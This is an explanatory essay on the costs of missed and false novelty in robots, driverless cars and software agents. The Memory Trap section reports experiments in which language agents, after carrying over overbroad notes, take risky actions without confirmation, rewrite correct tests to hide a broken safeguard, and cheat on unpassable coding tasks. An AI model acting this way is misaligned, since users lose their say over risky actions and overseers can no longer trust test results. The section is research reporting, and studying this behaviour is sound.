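# Missed novelty and false novelty: the unequal costs of two errors in open-world agents

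## What are the two errors?

An open-world agent is a robot, vehicle or computer program that works in surroundings its makers could not fully anticipate. Most machine learning instead makes the closed-world assumption that data arriving after training will resemble the training data and contain no new kinds of thing. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes cases where this assumption fails, such as a self-driving car that meets a deer when its training data contained none, or a lung-diagnosis model that predates COVID-19. An open-world agent can make two opposite errors. It can mistake something new for something familiar, which is a *missed novelty*, or something familiar for something new, which is a *false novelty*.

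Suppose a delivery robot has carried groceries along one town's pavements for a year. One morning, a road crew has poured fresh concrete on its route. On camera, the wet slab looks much like ordinary pavement, which has always borne the robot's weight. If the robot drives on, it has missed a novelty, and it sinks because it acted on knowledge that does not apply to wet concrete. The next day, a scaffold casts a shadow across the path. The robot has crossed thousands of shadows, but it stops at this one and calls a human operator. This is a false novelty. It wastes the operator's time, and the groceries get warm during the delay.

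| | The robot treats it as known | The robot treats it as novel |
|---|---|---|
| **Known input** (a shadow) | It drives on, correctly | False novelty: it stops for nothing |
| **Novel input** (wet concrete) | Missed novelty: it drives into the slab | It stops or goes round, correctly |

A known (or familiar) input is of a kind that the agent's training or experience has prepared it to handle. A novel input differs from that experience in a way that can matter to the agent's task.

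An agent's behavior determines whether it has made either error. A controller with no alarm treats every input as known, so it misses every novelty it meets but never reports a false one. A robot that calls its operator at every paving stone misses no novel stones but raises a false alarm at every familiar one. Useful agents fall between these extremes, and making one quicker to flag inputs as novel usually reduces missed novelties but increases false ones.

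### Novel to whom, and for which task?

An input is novel relative to a particular agent, and it stops being novel once the agent has learned about it. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that greets hotel guests. A guest called David is novel to the robot until it has asked his name and taken some pictures, so on his next visit he is a known guest. The robot can make both errors. Treating a known guest as new is false novelty, and treating a new guest as known is missed novelty.

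Whether a novelty matters depends on the task as much as on the agent. A tiger is new to a classifier that has seen only dogs and chickens under the label "animal". The novelty is harmless if the task is to sort animals from furniture, because the label still fits, but not if the task is to decide what to approach. Similarly, Liu and colleagues want a self-driving car to attend to a strange object on the road and ignore strange objects in the shops alongside it.

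*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) defines a change of environment by its effect on the task. New environments count as different only if $C_{D'}(\pi) > C_D(\pi)$, where $C_D(\pi)$ is the average cost that a control policy $\pi$ incurs in environments like those of its training, and $C_{D'}(\pi)$ is its average cost in the new ones. A drone whose steering is insensitive to colour and lighting should therefore raise no alarm when the lights change, but should raise one when obstacles stand closer together. The drone can apply this strict test only after flying a few times and incurring the costs. The test therefore suits a lasting change of surroundings better than a single slab of wet concrete, where the accident happens on the first trial. This is why the definition above requires only that a novel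 input differ in a way that *can* matter.

Difficulty is easy to confuse with novelty. A smudged house number that could be a 1 or a 7 is hard to read, but it isn't new to a robot that has read thousands of house numbers, including smudged ones. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) separates the two for this reason. A system may sensibly decline to answer in both cases, but a hard input is an ambiguous example of something familiar.

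Rare events are harder to classify. A chief executive's salary lies far outside the range of everyone else's, as Liu and colleagues point out, but it surprises nobody who knows what chief executives earn. Likewise, a horse on the pavement is unusual but still a known input for a robot with enough experience of horses. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that a trained model can fail on rare inputs even when the world has not shifted, because a finite training set represented them poorly. A robot that has seen two horses in a million images may be no better prepared than one that has seen none. Whether a rare input counts as known depends on whether experience has equipped the agent to handle it, and a single past example does not show that it has.

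Sensor noise changes the signal while the world stays the same. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021, condensed from a longer 2020 preprint) describes a transmission glitch that corrupts the picture of a scene the agent has already viewed. Everyday graininess is among any robot's known inputs because the robot has experienced it before. A new kind of corruption makes the input novel even though nothing in the street is, and the robot may be right to distrust that input.

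### Dissimilarity and regret

The framework of Boult and colleagues distinguishes between how much a situation differs from what the agent has experienced and what the agent loses by acting as it does. People tend to conflate the two when they call a situation "novel".

A *dissimilarity function* answers the question of distance. It takes two states of the world and returns a number, zero or more, for how much they differ as far as the task is concerned. A new state $w'$ is novel if even its nearest neighbour in the agent's history $E$ lies further away than some tolerance $\delta$:

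$$\min_{w \in E} D(w, w') > \delta.$$

The history here includes every state the agent has been through, even those it doesn't remember. Boult and colleagues define one such function on the world and another on the agent's sensor readings, since the two can differ. If wet and dry concrete gave identical camera images, the slab would be an *imperceptible* novelty in their terms. The robot would then need another sensor, because more caution about camera images would not help.

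A *regret function* answers the question of loss. It takes the loss $\ell$ from the action $a$ that the agent chose and subtracts the loss from the best action $a^*$ available on the same observation $x$:

$$R(x, a) = \ell(x, a) - \ell(x, a^*).$$

Missed novelty corresponds to their "ignored novelty," a new state that the agent does not register as new. Their "faux novelty" is broader than false novelty because it also includes a corrupted picture of an unchanged scene, even when the agent raises no alarm about it.

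Boult and colleagues use CartPole as their worked example. In this standard test problem, a cart carries an upright pole, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The run fails when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. It can't observe gravity, the pole's length, the strength of a push or any sideways force on the cart. Boult and colleagues gave the agent a fixed internal model of the physics, which it uses at each step to simulate both pushes and pick the one that should leave the pole closer to upright. They then changed the real physics without changing the model.

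They measured dissimilarity by starting the old and new worlds from the same observed state, applying the same push, and averaging the squared difference between the resulting states over whole runs. This amounts to the agent's prediction error. It grew with both the change in push strength and the sideways force, so both changes are novel by this measure.

The agent, however, kept the pole up just as well as before when gravity, pole length or push strength changed, although every simulation it ran used the wrong values. Its performance under these changes fell only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that a single one threw the pole out of range. A sideways force did reduce performance, more so the further it was from the value the agent assumed. The agent has only two actions, pushing one way or the other. A wrong value for gravity makes its forecast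 of how far the pole will swing less accurate, but presumably seldom changes which way it pushes, whereas a steady force from one side can reverse that choice.

An agent can therefore miss some novelty without harm, and Boult and colleagues conclude that a near-optimal agent can ignore any novelty with zero regret. But this helps only in hindsight, because an agent that meets strange gravity for the first time cannot know what its regret will be. Boult and colleagues also warn against deciding in advance what will matter to a task. Regret also depends on which actions are available. Once the sideways force exceeds the push, the pole falls whatever the agent does, so the formula gives zero regret even though the run is lost. If a delivery robot in a similar position could call its operator but didn't, its regret might be large.

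CartPole is a toy problem, but present-day robot controllers show a similar split. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen of them on simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each of the 8,000 cases paired two runs with identical actions until the gripper neared its object, at which point a single thing changed in one of the runs. When the lighting changed, the success rate fell by less than four percentage points for thirteen of the fourteen controllers, and five did slightly better. When the target object moved, every controller's success rate fell by between 24 and 53 points.

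The same change can also severely impair one agent and barely affect another. A shifted camera lowered the success rate of the controller X-VLA by 56 points but left that of HiMem-WAM about the same. Sensor noise lowered success rates by 17 to 68 points, even though nothing in the scene was out of place. For X-VLA, cleaning up the corrupted images recovered some of that loss, but this would not help when an object has moved. These figures measure the effect of change on performance, and they measure missed novelty only indirectly, because Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the task succeeded. A controller that failed may have detected the change but had no good response to it.

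### Out-of-distribution inputs, abstention and coverage

Dissimilarity and regret are hard to use as they stand, since they call for a full record of the agent's history and an oracle to score its actions. Researchers who build detectors mostly work with a statistical stand-in, the *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input: an input from a different probability distribution than the one that produced the training data. In the example of Narasimhan and colleagues, a classifier learns from pictures of cats and dogs and then receives pictures of aeroplanes. The usual model of deployment is a mixture,

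$$p(x) = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{known}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{novel}}(x),$$

in which $\pi$ is the base rate of novelty, the share of incoming inputs that are novel.

Sinha and colleagues observe that there is no agreed definition of what makes data out of distribution (OOD). The label covers quite different events. A delivery drone trained on daytime images may fly at night, it may move to a country with more pedestrians, or its motors may wear out so that the same command no longer has the same effect. Being OOD is also an imperfect stand-in for novelty. New lighting is OOD but may be irrelevant, and the robot may still fail on the horse that is poorly represented in its training data, even though the horse is in distribution.

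An agent that suspects novelty can *abstain*, that is, decline to predict, answer or act as usual. For language models, *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to provide an answer. *Selective prediction* is prediction by a system that may abstain on some inputs. For classifiers it is usually called "selective classification", a name that comes from *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). Others called it classification with a reject option. Formally, such a system consists of a predictor $f$ and a selector $g$ that returns 1 for "answer" and 0 for "abstain". *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses the same pair for language models. A system can also keep a rejected prediction. In *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026),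 on identifying molecules from mass spectra, it can stay on file as a low-confidence candidate for an expert to check.

*Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the system does not abstain. A robot that faces 1,000 crossings, handles 950 alone and calls the operator for 50 has a coverage of 95%. Selective risk is the average loss on the inputs the system accepts. If 19 of those 950 crossings go wrong, the robot's selective risk is 2%. El-Yaniv and Wiener mainly studied the trade-off between the two, in which a system that answers less often can be right more often when it does answer.

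Coverage by itself reveals little about which error an agent makes. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, write out total coverage for a mixture of known and novel inputs. With $f$ now standing for the share of known inputs the agent wrongly rejects and $m$ for the share of novel inputs it wrongly accepts, their expression becomes

$$\text{coverage} = (1-\pi)(1-f) + \pi m.$$

If 2% of inputs are novel, an agent that catches every novelty and stops at 4.4% of known inputs has a coverage of about 93.7%. An agent that misses every novelty and stops at 6.4% of known inputs has about the same coverage.

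### The trouble with "false positive"

Papers that report error rates use "false positive" in two opposite senses. Narasimhan and colleagues and Farid and colleagues use it for a known input that the detector wrongly flags as OOD. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, treat known inputs as the positive class, so their false positive is a novel input that the system accepts. They use the same convention in their later work on SCOD.

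Both usages are reasonable. People who think of the detector as an alarm treat flagging an input as novel as the positive event, while people who think of it as a gatekeeper treat accepting an input as known as the positive event. But a false positive rate of 5% means that the robot halts at one in twenty known inputs under the first usage, and that it drives on past one in twenty novel inputs under the second. "Coverage" can be ambiguous in a similar way. When there are no novel inputs, coverage is the share of *known* inputs that a system accepts. Once the stream includes novel inputs, that share can differ from the coverage of the whole stream. The terms missed novelty and false novelty identify which kind of input the agent got wrong, whichever class an author counts as positive.

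## What harm does each error do?

The delivery robot's mistakes with the wet concrete and the shadow did fairly little harm. Driverless cars make the same two errors at higher speed and among strangers. Their makers have to file reports with US regulators, so many of the best-documented cases involve cars.

### Missed novelty on the road

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car had reported no sensor fault. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between "other" (an unknown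 object) and "vehicle" before it tried "bicycle".

The switching mattered because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Without those positions, it predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue along the adjacent lane, as traffic normally does. It did not predict that the woman would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. The software could predict that someone would cross mid-block only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian.

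Driving systems are familiar with pedestrians and bicycles, but this one evidently wasn't equipped to handle the combination of a person on foot beside a bicycle, far from a crosswalk, and it drove on as if among ordinary traffic. That makes the crash a missed novelty, though an odd one, because the software did at times label the object unknown. The label made little difference because the car was designed to treat unknown objects as stationary and disregard them unless they lay directly in its path.

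Uber told the NTSB that it had programmed the car to pause for one second before any emergency braking because false alarms would otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres. This pause, called "action suppression", was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over. It began with 1.2 seconds left, when the software predicted a collision that it could no longer steer around. The car did not then alert the operator, who was looking down while a television show streamed on her phone. When the pause ended, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because its design ruled out hard braking that would only make a collision less severe. It hit the woman at about 39 mph.

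The pause probably did less harm than the software's earlier failure to settle on a label. When the pause began, the hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the impact, although it might have reduced the speed. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 243 feet away, and by the braking limits in the report it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet. A car that braked whenever its software couldn't settle on a label would have stopped in time. It would presumably also have braked for many harmless objects, which is what Uber was trying to prevent. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when this can only lessen the impact.

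On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but hit her as well. The taxi's worst decision was to pull over after it had stopped. Cruise later acknowledged that this dragged the woman about 20 feet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software could respond to a collision by staying put or by pulling over out of traffic, depending on features such as where the impact occurred. It classified this impact as a side collision, so it pulled over. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of one camera the whole time. According to engineering findings reported by Electrek (2024), the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

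Pulling over was disastrous with a person under the car, although it is sensible after many collisions because a car stopped in a live lane is an obstacle. The investigators, quoted in IoT World Today, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. Staying still until somebody checked would have blocked traffic for a few minutes.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Errors this rare are hard to find in advance. The faulty software had been in production since October 2021, and after the accident Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to work out when the fault could recur.

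Many missed novelties hurt nobody. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, in early November 2026. The recall that followed covered eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three came after a software update on 6 November that Waymo had meant to reduce such entries (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

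NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, lists thirteen earlier entries by Waymo cars into freeway work zones, in April and May. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones on a single day. Waymo said the cars either failed to recognise the zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Only the first is clearly a missed novelty, and the filing doesn't give the number of entries due to each cause.

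None of these 24 or so entries caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, because the closures contain workers, vehicles and equipment. The lack of injuries is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the entries were independent, 24 without an injury would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an injury rate as high as about one in eight. Seven of them happened on one day in one area, so they weren't independent, and the evidence is weaker still. An agent that learned only from outcomes would have treated each entry as evidence that driving into a closed lane is acceptable.

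### The cost of needless stops

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars began to stall. Videos showed several of them stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the software already treated dark signals as four-way stops, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars occasionally requested confirmation of their choice from a remote human. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

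On this account, the dark lights were a known input and most of the requests were presumably unnecessary, which makes those requests false novelties. The citywide power cut was more unusual than dark lights at any single junction, so someone looking at the whole city might fairly have called the day novel. Waymo gave no figures for the requests or the delays.

One needless request does almost no harm, but requests share a queue. If remote staff can answer 100 requests an hour, and a power cut raises the number they receive from 50 an hour to 150 for three hours, 150 cars will be waiting at the end, and the last will get its answer an hour and a half later. Stalled cars also obstruct one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. Much of the harm fell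 on other road users, on a day when the city wanted its streets clear for first responders. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to park.

Braking when nothing is in the way is a more abrupt form of the same error, and it mainly endangers whoever is driving behind. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months of sudden, unexpected braking, often at highway speed. The agency knew of no crashes or injuries at that point. Complaints are a poor measure of frequency because nobody knows how many drivers had the same experience and didn't report it.

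### Alarms that people stop heeding

Hospitals have measured false alarms for longer than car makers have. A nurse who answers heart monitor alarms is in much the same position as a robot's remote operator, although the monitor looks for danger rather than novelty. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors at the 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. They checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

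People who hear that many alarms respond more slowly, turn the volume down or switch the alarm off, which is called *alarm fatigue*. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. In some of these cases staff had wrongly switched off alarms, but others had no alarm or one that nobody could hear, so false alarms don't account for all 80 deaths.

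Even a good detector can cause alarm fatigue. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 99% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of known ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it raises 5,094 alarms, of which only 99 are genuine. An operator who dismisses every alarm unread will be right 98% of the time, but will miss all 99 novel inputs that the detector caught.

Designers can also react to false alarms, as Uber's did with the one-second pause. A Waymo recall over school buses may be another example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. It also mentions features Waymo designed to avoid impeding priority vehicles. If those features prompted the cars to move, a remedy for false alarms caused misses.

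### The Memory Trap experiments

Language agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, can now record this sort of impatience and act on it later. Many keep notes between sessions so that users need not repeat instructions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to see what happens when an agent carries a note from a harmless job into a job where the note doesn't fit.

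In the first experiment, an agent did one of twenty minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When it first asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected with a line like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session with a much more serious simulated task, such as a change to a payment run. A model acting as judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10, and those of the later tasks at 9. In 200 of the 300 later scenarios, the agent could find a reason to ask the user before going ahead by looking at its surroundings. In the other 100, it could find the problem by running a check itself.

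Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task. The permission came from coding, but it affected everyday matters such as education about as much as code. It also suppressed checks that would not have bothered the user.

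Two further experiments used different lessons. In one, agents repaired outdated software tests, then encountered correct tests that were failing because a safeguard was broken. Many agents rewrote these tests to pass, which hid the fault, when they should have left them failing and reported the problem. In the other, users described being harmed by feedback that failed to point out errors, and the agents later judged sound arguments.

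| Lesson in the note | Later error | Model | No memory | With note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask for confirmation | Takes a risky everyday action without asking | Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 79% |
| Don't ask for confirmation | Takes a risky everyday action without asking | Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 58% |
| Update failing tests | Hides a broken safeguard | Sonnet 5 | 3% | 82% |
| Update failing tests | Cheats on coding tasks that can't be passed honestly | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
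| Update failing tests | Cheats on coding tasks that can't be passed honestly | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |
| Be rigorous | Finds flaws in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |

The first five rows are close to missed novelty, since the agent treats a new situation as one that its old permission or procedure covers. The models could evidently handle many of these situations, because they usually did so without the note. In the last row, the agent errs in the opposite direction by finding fault with a sound argument. This is not strictly false novelty, but it is a similar needless rejection. Memory therefore pushes an agent to follow its last lesson whether or not the lesson applies, which can make the agent overcritical as well as careless.

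Liang and colleagues found two ways for this to happen. An agent can write the note too broadly, or it can apply a note (or even a full transcript) beyond the situation it describes. Of 599 permission notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. One recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Raw transcripts of the same chores keep all the original context, but they still raised the two models' rate of unsafe actions to between 10 and 60%. In the broken-safeguard test, however, the harm came almost entirely from the note, since Sonnet 5 hid the fault in under 1% of runs when it had a transcript instead. Narrower notes may not fully solve the problem, because the judged breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely.

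These rates don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong. The researchers built the scenarios to bring out harmful effects, and nearly all the models came from one company. Every scenario in the permission experiment also contained a good reason to check, so the results don't measure how many pointless questions the notes would have spared users on ordinary days.

### Is missed novelty always worse?

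Missed novelty is arguably the worse error because its harm can be impossible to undo. A car that stops for a shadow can set off again, and may have learned something in the meantime, but nothing could undo the death of the pedestrian hit by the Uber car in Tempe. The harm from missed novelty also tends to fall on one person who had no say in the matter, whereas a needless stop causes small inconveniences for passengers, remote staff and other drivers. A company notices those inconveniences every day, which may tempt it to tune its system towards fewer alarms until somebody gets hurt.

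But this argument compares the worst missed novelty with a mild case of false novelty. Many missed novelties do no harm, like the altered gravity that the CartPole agent could ignore. Stopping can also do harm. A car that halts at a junction may hold up an ambulance, and a hard, needless stop on a freeway could kill somebody in a car behind, which is as irreversible as a death caused by failing to stop.

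The harm also depends on how often each error happens. Cruise estimated one dangerous misjudgement every 10 million to 100 million miles. If a more cautious rule prevented it but caused one needless stop every 1,000 miles, there would be between 10,000 and 100,000 needless stops for each accident prevented. Many people would accept that if each stop meant a minute's delay in a quiet street, but if a few stops caused rear-end collisions, the rule might injure more people than it saved. Cruise's actual remedy was far less disruptive, because it changed only how the cars respond after a collision, when a wait is easy to justify.

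Alarm fatigue complicates the comparison further, because false alarms can cause misses. After a night of false alarms, a nurse may silence a monitor and then miss the emergency that kills a patient. Past some point, making an alarm more sensitive causes the people who are supposed to respond to miss more emergencies. Even if misses are always the more harmful error, a designer has to account for this effect when deciding how readily the alarm should sound.

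So missed novelty is the worse error where stopping is safe and brief, and where stops are rare enough that people still take them seriously. Those conditions held for the Cruise taxi with a woman beneath it, but not for the Waymo cars in the power cut. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. That change will prevent many pointless waits, but it will also send a car forward at the occasional junction where a human would have spotted something wrong. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often that happens and how bad the results are.

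## How do the costs decide when an agent should act?

Whether a Waymo car should cross a dark junction without asking depends on how likely it is that something is wrong and how much worse a bad crossing would be than a needless wait. The same two quantities determine the choice for any agent that can either act as usual or be cautious. The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the lower expected cost, which is the average cost over many inputs that look equally suspicious.

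### The two-action rule

Suppose the delivery robot's makers price each outcome in minutes of staff time, with these illustrative figures:

| | Known input (a shadow) | Novel input (wet concrete) |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot drives on** | 0 | 520 |
| **The robot stops and calls** | 1 | 20 |

Calling the operator about a shadow wastes one minute, and driving over it wastes none. Driving into wet concrete wastes 520 minutes, because somebody has to dig the robot out and repair the slab. Stopping at the slab takes 20 minutes, while the operator finds a way round. The extra cost of acting on a novel input is therefore $M = 520 - 20 = 500$ minutes, and the extra cost of caution on a known one is $F = 1 - 0 = 1$ minute.

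Let $q$ be the probability that the input is novel, given everything the robot can observe. Compared with caution, acting costs $M$ more with probability $q$ and saves $F$ with probability $1-q$. It is cheaper on average as long as $qM < (1-q)F$, which rearranges to

$$q < \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

For this robot the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so it should call the operator even when it is 99.7% sure that a surface is ordinary pavement. The threshold would be 50% if $F$ and $M$ were equal, 9.1% at a cost ratio $M/F$ of 10, and 2% at a ratio of 50. Any threshold also implies a cost ratio, even if the robot's makers never discussed one. A robot that stops at a 5% chance of novelty treats a missed novelty as 19 times as costly as a needless stop.

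The choice depends only on the differences $M$ and $F$, so any cost that the agent incurs either way does not affect it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how easily people make mistakes when they draw up the cost table. The table supplied with a set of German credit data listed a bank's costs as 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. But refusing a loan neither costs nor earns the bank money, so both entries for refusal should be 0. The 1 is a lost profit, and it should appear as a gain in the cell for lending to a good customer. The faulty table gives the wrong totals but the right decisions, because it still has $M = 5$ and $F = 1$. A designer who entered the profit in both places would double $F$ and raise the threshold from 1/6 to 2/7.

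The agent has a decision to make only if both $M$ and $F$ are positive. For example, when neither of the CartPole agent's pushes can counter a sideways force, caution doesn't help, so $M$ is zero and the agent might as well act.

$M$ is also an average over all the novel inputs that look alike to the agent, including the harmless ones. Averaging the thresholds instead gives a different answer. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, illustrate this with a commuter who looks at the sky and decides whether to cycle. If getting wet loses the commuter 10 points in light rain and 90 in heavy rain, the best cut-off for the average loss of 50 isn't the average of the two cut-offs. If the robot's $M$ is equally likely to be 10 or 990, the average is 500 and the right threshold is 0.2%, whereas the two thresholds average 4.6%.

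### Chow's reject rule

Designers of machines that read printed characters needed a rule like this early on. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the reading of worn or noisy print as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer first assigns a weight to the consequences of each decision, then chooses the system with the lowest expected risk. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out the best rule for rejecting a character and the general relation between errors and rejections.

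In the modern version set out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021), a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0, and a rejection costs $c$ whatever the character is. The machine should reject whenever the probability of its best guess is at most $1-c$. If $c$ is 0.2, it should read a character only when it is more than 80% sure of it.

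This is the two-action rule with "the machine would be wrong" in place of "the input is novel". Rejecting a character that the machine would have misread reduces the loss by $1-c$, and rejecting one it would have read correctly increases the loss by $c$. The threshold is then $c/(c + 1 - c) = c$, so the machine should answer only when its chance of error is below $c$.

Chow's characters were hard to read, but they all came from a known alphabet. Franc and colleagues add a term for novel inputs to Chow's rule, and their version reduces to his when the base rate of novel inputs is zero.

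### The base rate and the density ratio

The probability $q$ depends partly on the input and partly on how common novelty is. To separate the two, write $g(x) = p_{\text{novel}}(x)/p_{\text{known}}(x)$ for the density ratio, which is how much more likely the input is under the novel distribution than under the known one. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x),$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate of novelty. The agent should therefore act as usual only while

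$$g(x) < \frac{F}{M}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If one input in 1,000 is novel and $M$ is 500 times $F$, the threshold is 999/500, or about 2. The robot should stop once the camera image is twice as likely to occur on a novel surface as on a known one. At a cost ratio of 50, the image would have to be about 20 times as likely, and at a ratio of 10, about 100 times.

This form comes from signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s and which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, describes an ideal observer that computes the density ratio and answers "yes" when it exceeds a fixed number. Tanner also gives a short proof, due to Fox, that this is the best possible use of the evidence. Adapted to novelty, it runs as follows. Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which the agent is cautious. Compared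 with always acting, this policy saves an average of

$$\int_A \big[\pi M\,p_{\text{novel}}(x) - (1-\pi)F\,p_{\text{known}}(x)\big]\,dx$$

per input. The saving is greatest when $A$ contains every input for which the bracket is positive and none for which it is negative. The bracket is positive exactly when $g(x)$ exceeds the threshold above.

The base rate and the costs can favor opposite decisions. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener. Missing a bomb is far worse than searching a suitcase needlessly, which favors searching on slight evidence, but bombs are so rare that slight evidence is nearly always misleading. In the formula, making novelty ten times rarer almost exactly cancels a tenfold increase in $M$. Landy notes that people set the threshold poorly when one kind of case is much rarer than the other, which is a reason not to leave it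 to an operator's instinct.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* considers a hypothetical computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that catches all 20 can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be genuine. Yet if a missed break-in costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, an alarm is worth responding to even when only one in 400 like it is genuine, although people would soon start ignoring alarms at that rate.

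Base rates also change between training and deployment. Developers may train a detector on a collection in which half the images are novel, so that it reports a 50% chance of novelty for an image that fits both kinds equally well. On a street where one input in 1,000 is novel, the chance for that same image is 0.1%. Elkan proves a general formula for this correction, which multiplies the odds $q/(1-q)$ by the new value of $\pi/(1-\pi)$ and divides by the old one. The correction is valid only if only the proportions have changed. This is a strong assumption for novelty, because next year's novel inputs may look nothing like the ones in the collection.

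### Different thresholds for different actions

$M$ and $F$ depend on what the agent is about to do, so one agent needs several thresholds. Elkan's example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment of $x$ dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudster is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Here $M = x + 20$ and $F = 0.02x + 20$. The bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but it should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance is above 3.8%, even when the customer is probably honest.

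Doctors do something similar when they use one risk estimate to decide on several treatments. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, point out that a needless dangerous procedure does much more harm than a needless drug with few side effects. The same estimated risk of heart disease can therefore be high enough to justify the drug but too low to justify the procedure.

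A software agent that tidies a user's disk is in the same position. Suppose it finds a folder that looks like temporary files but has a 2% chance of being something unfamiliar that the user needs. Asking takes a minute of the user's time, so $F = 1$.

| Action | Harm if the folder is unfamiliar ($M$, in minutes) | Threshold | What to do at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the files | 2 | 33% | Go ahead |
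| Move them to a recycle bin | 20 | 4.8% | Go ahead |
| Delete them with no backup | 1,000 | 0.1% | Ask first |

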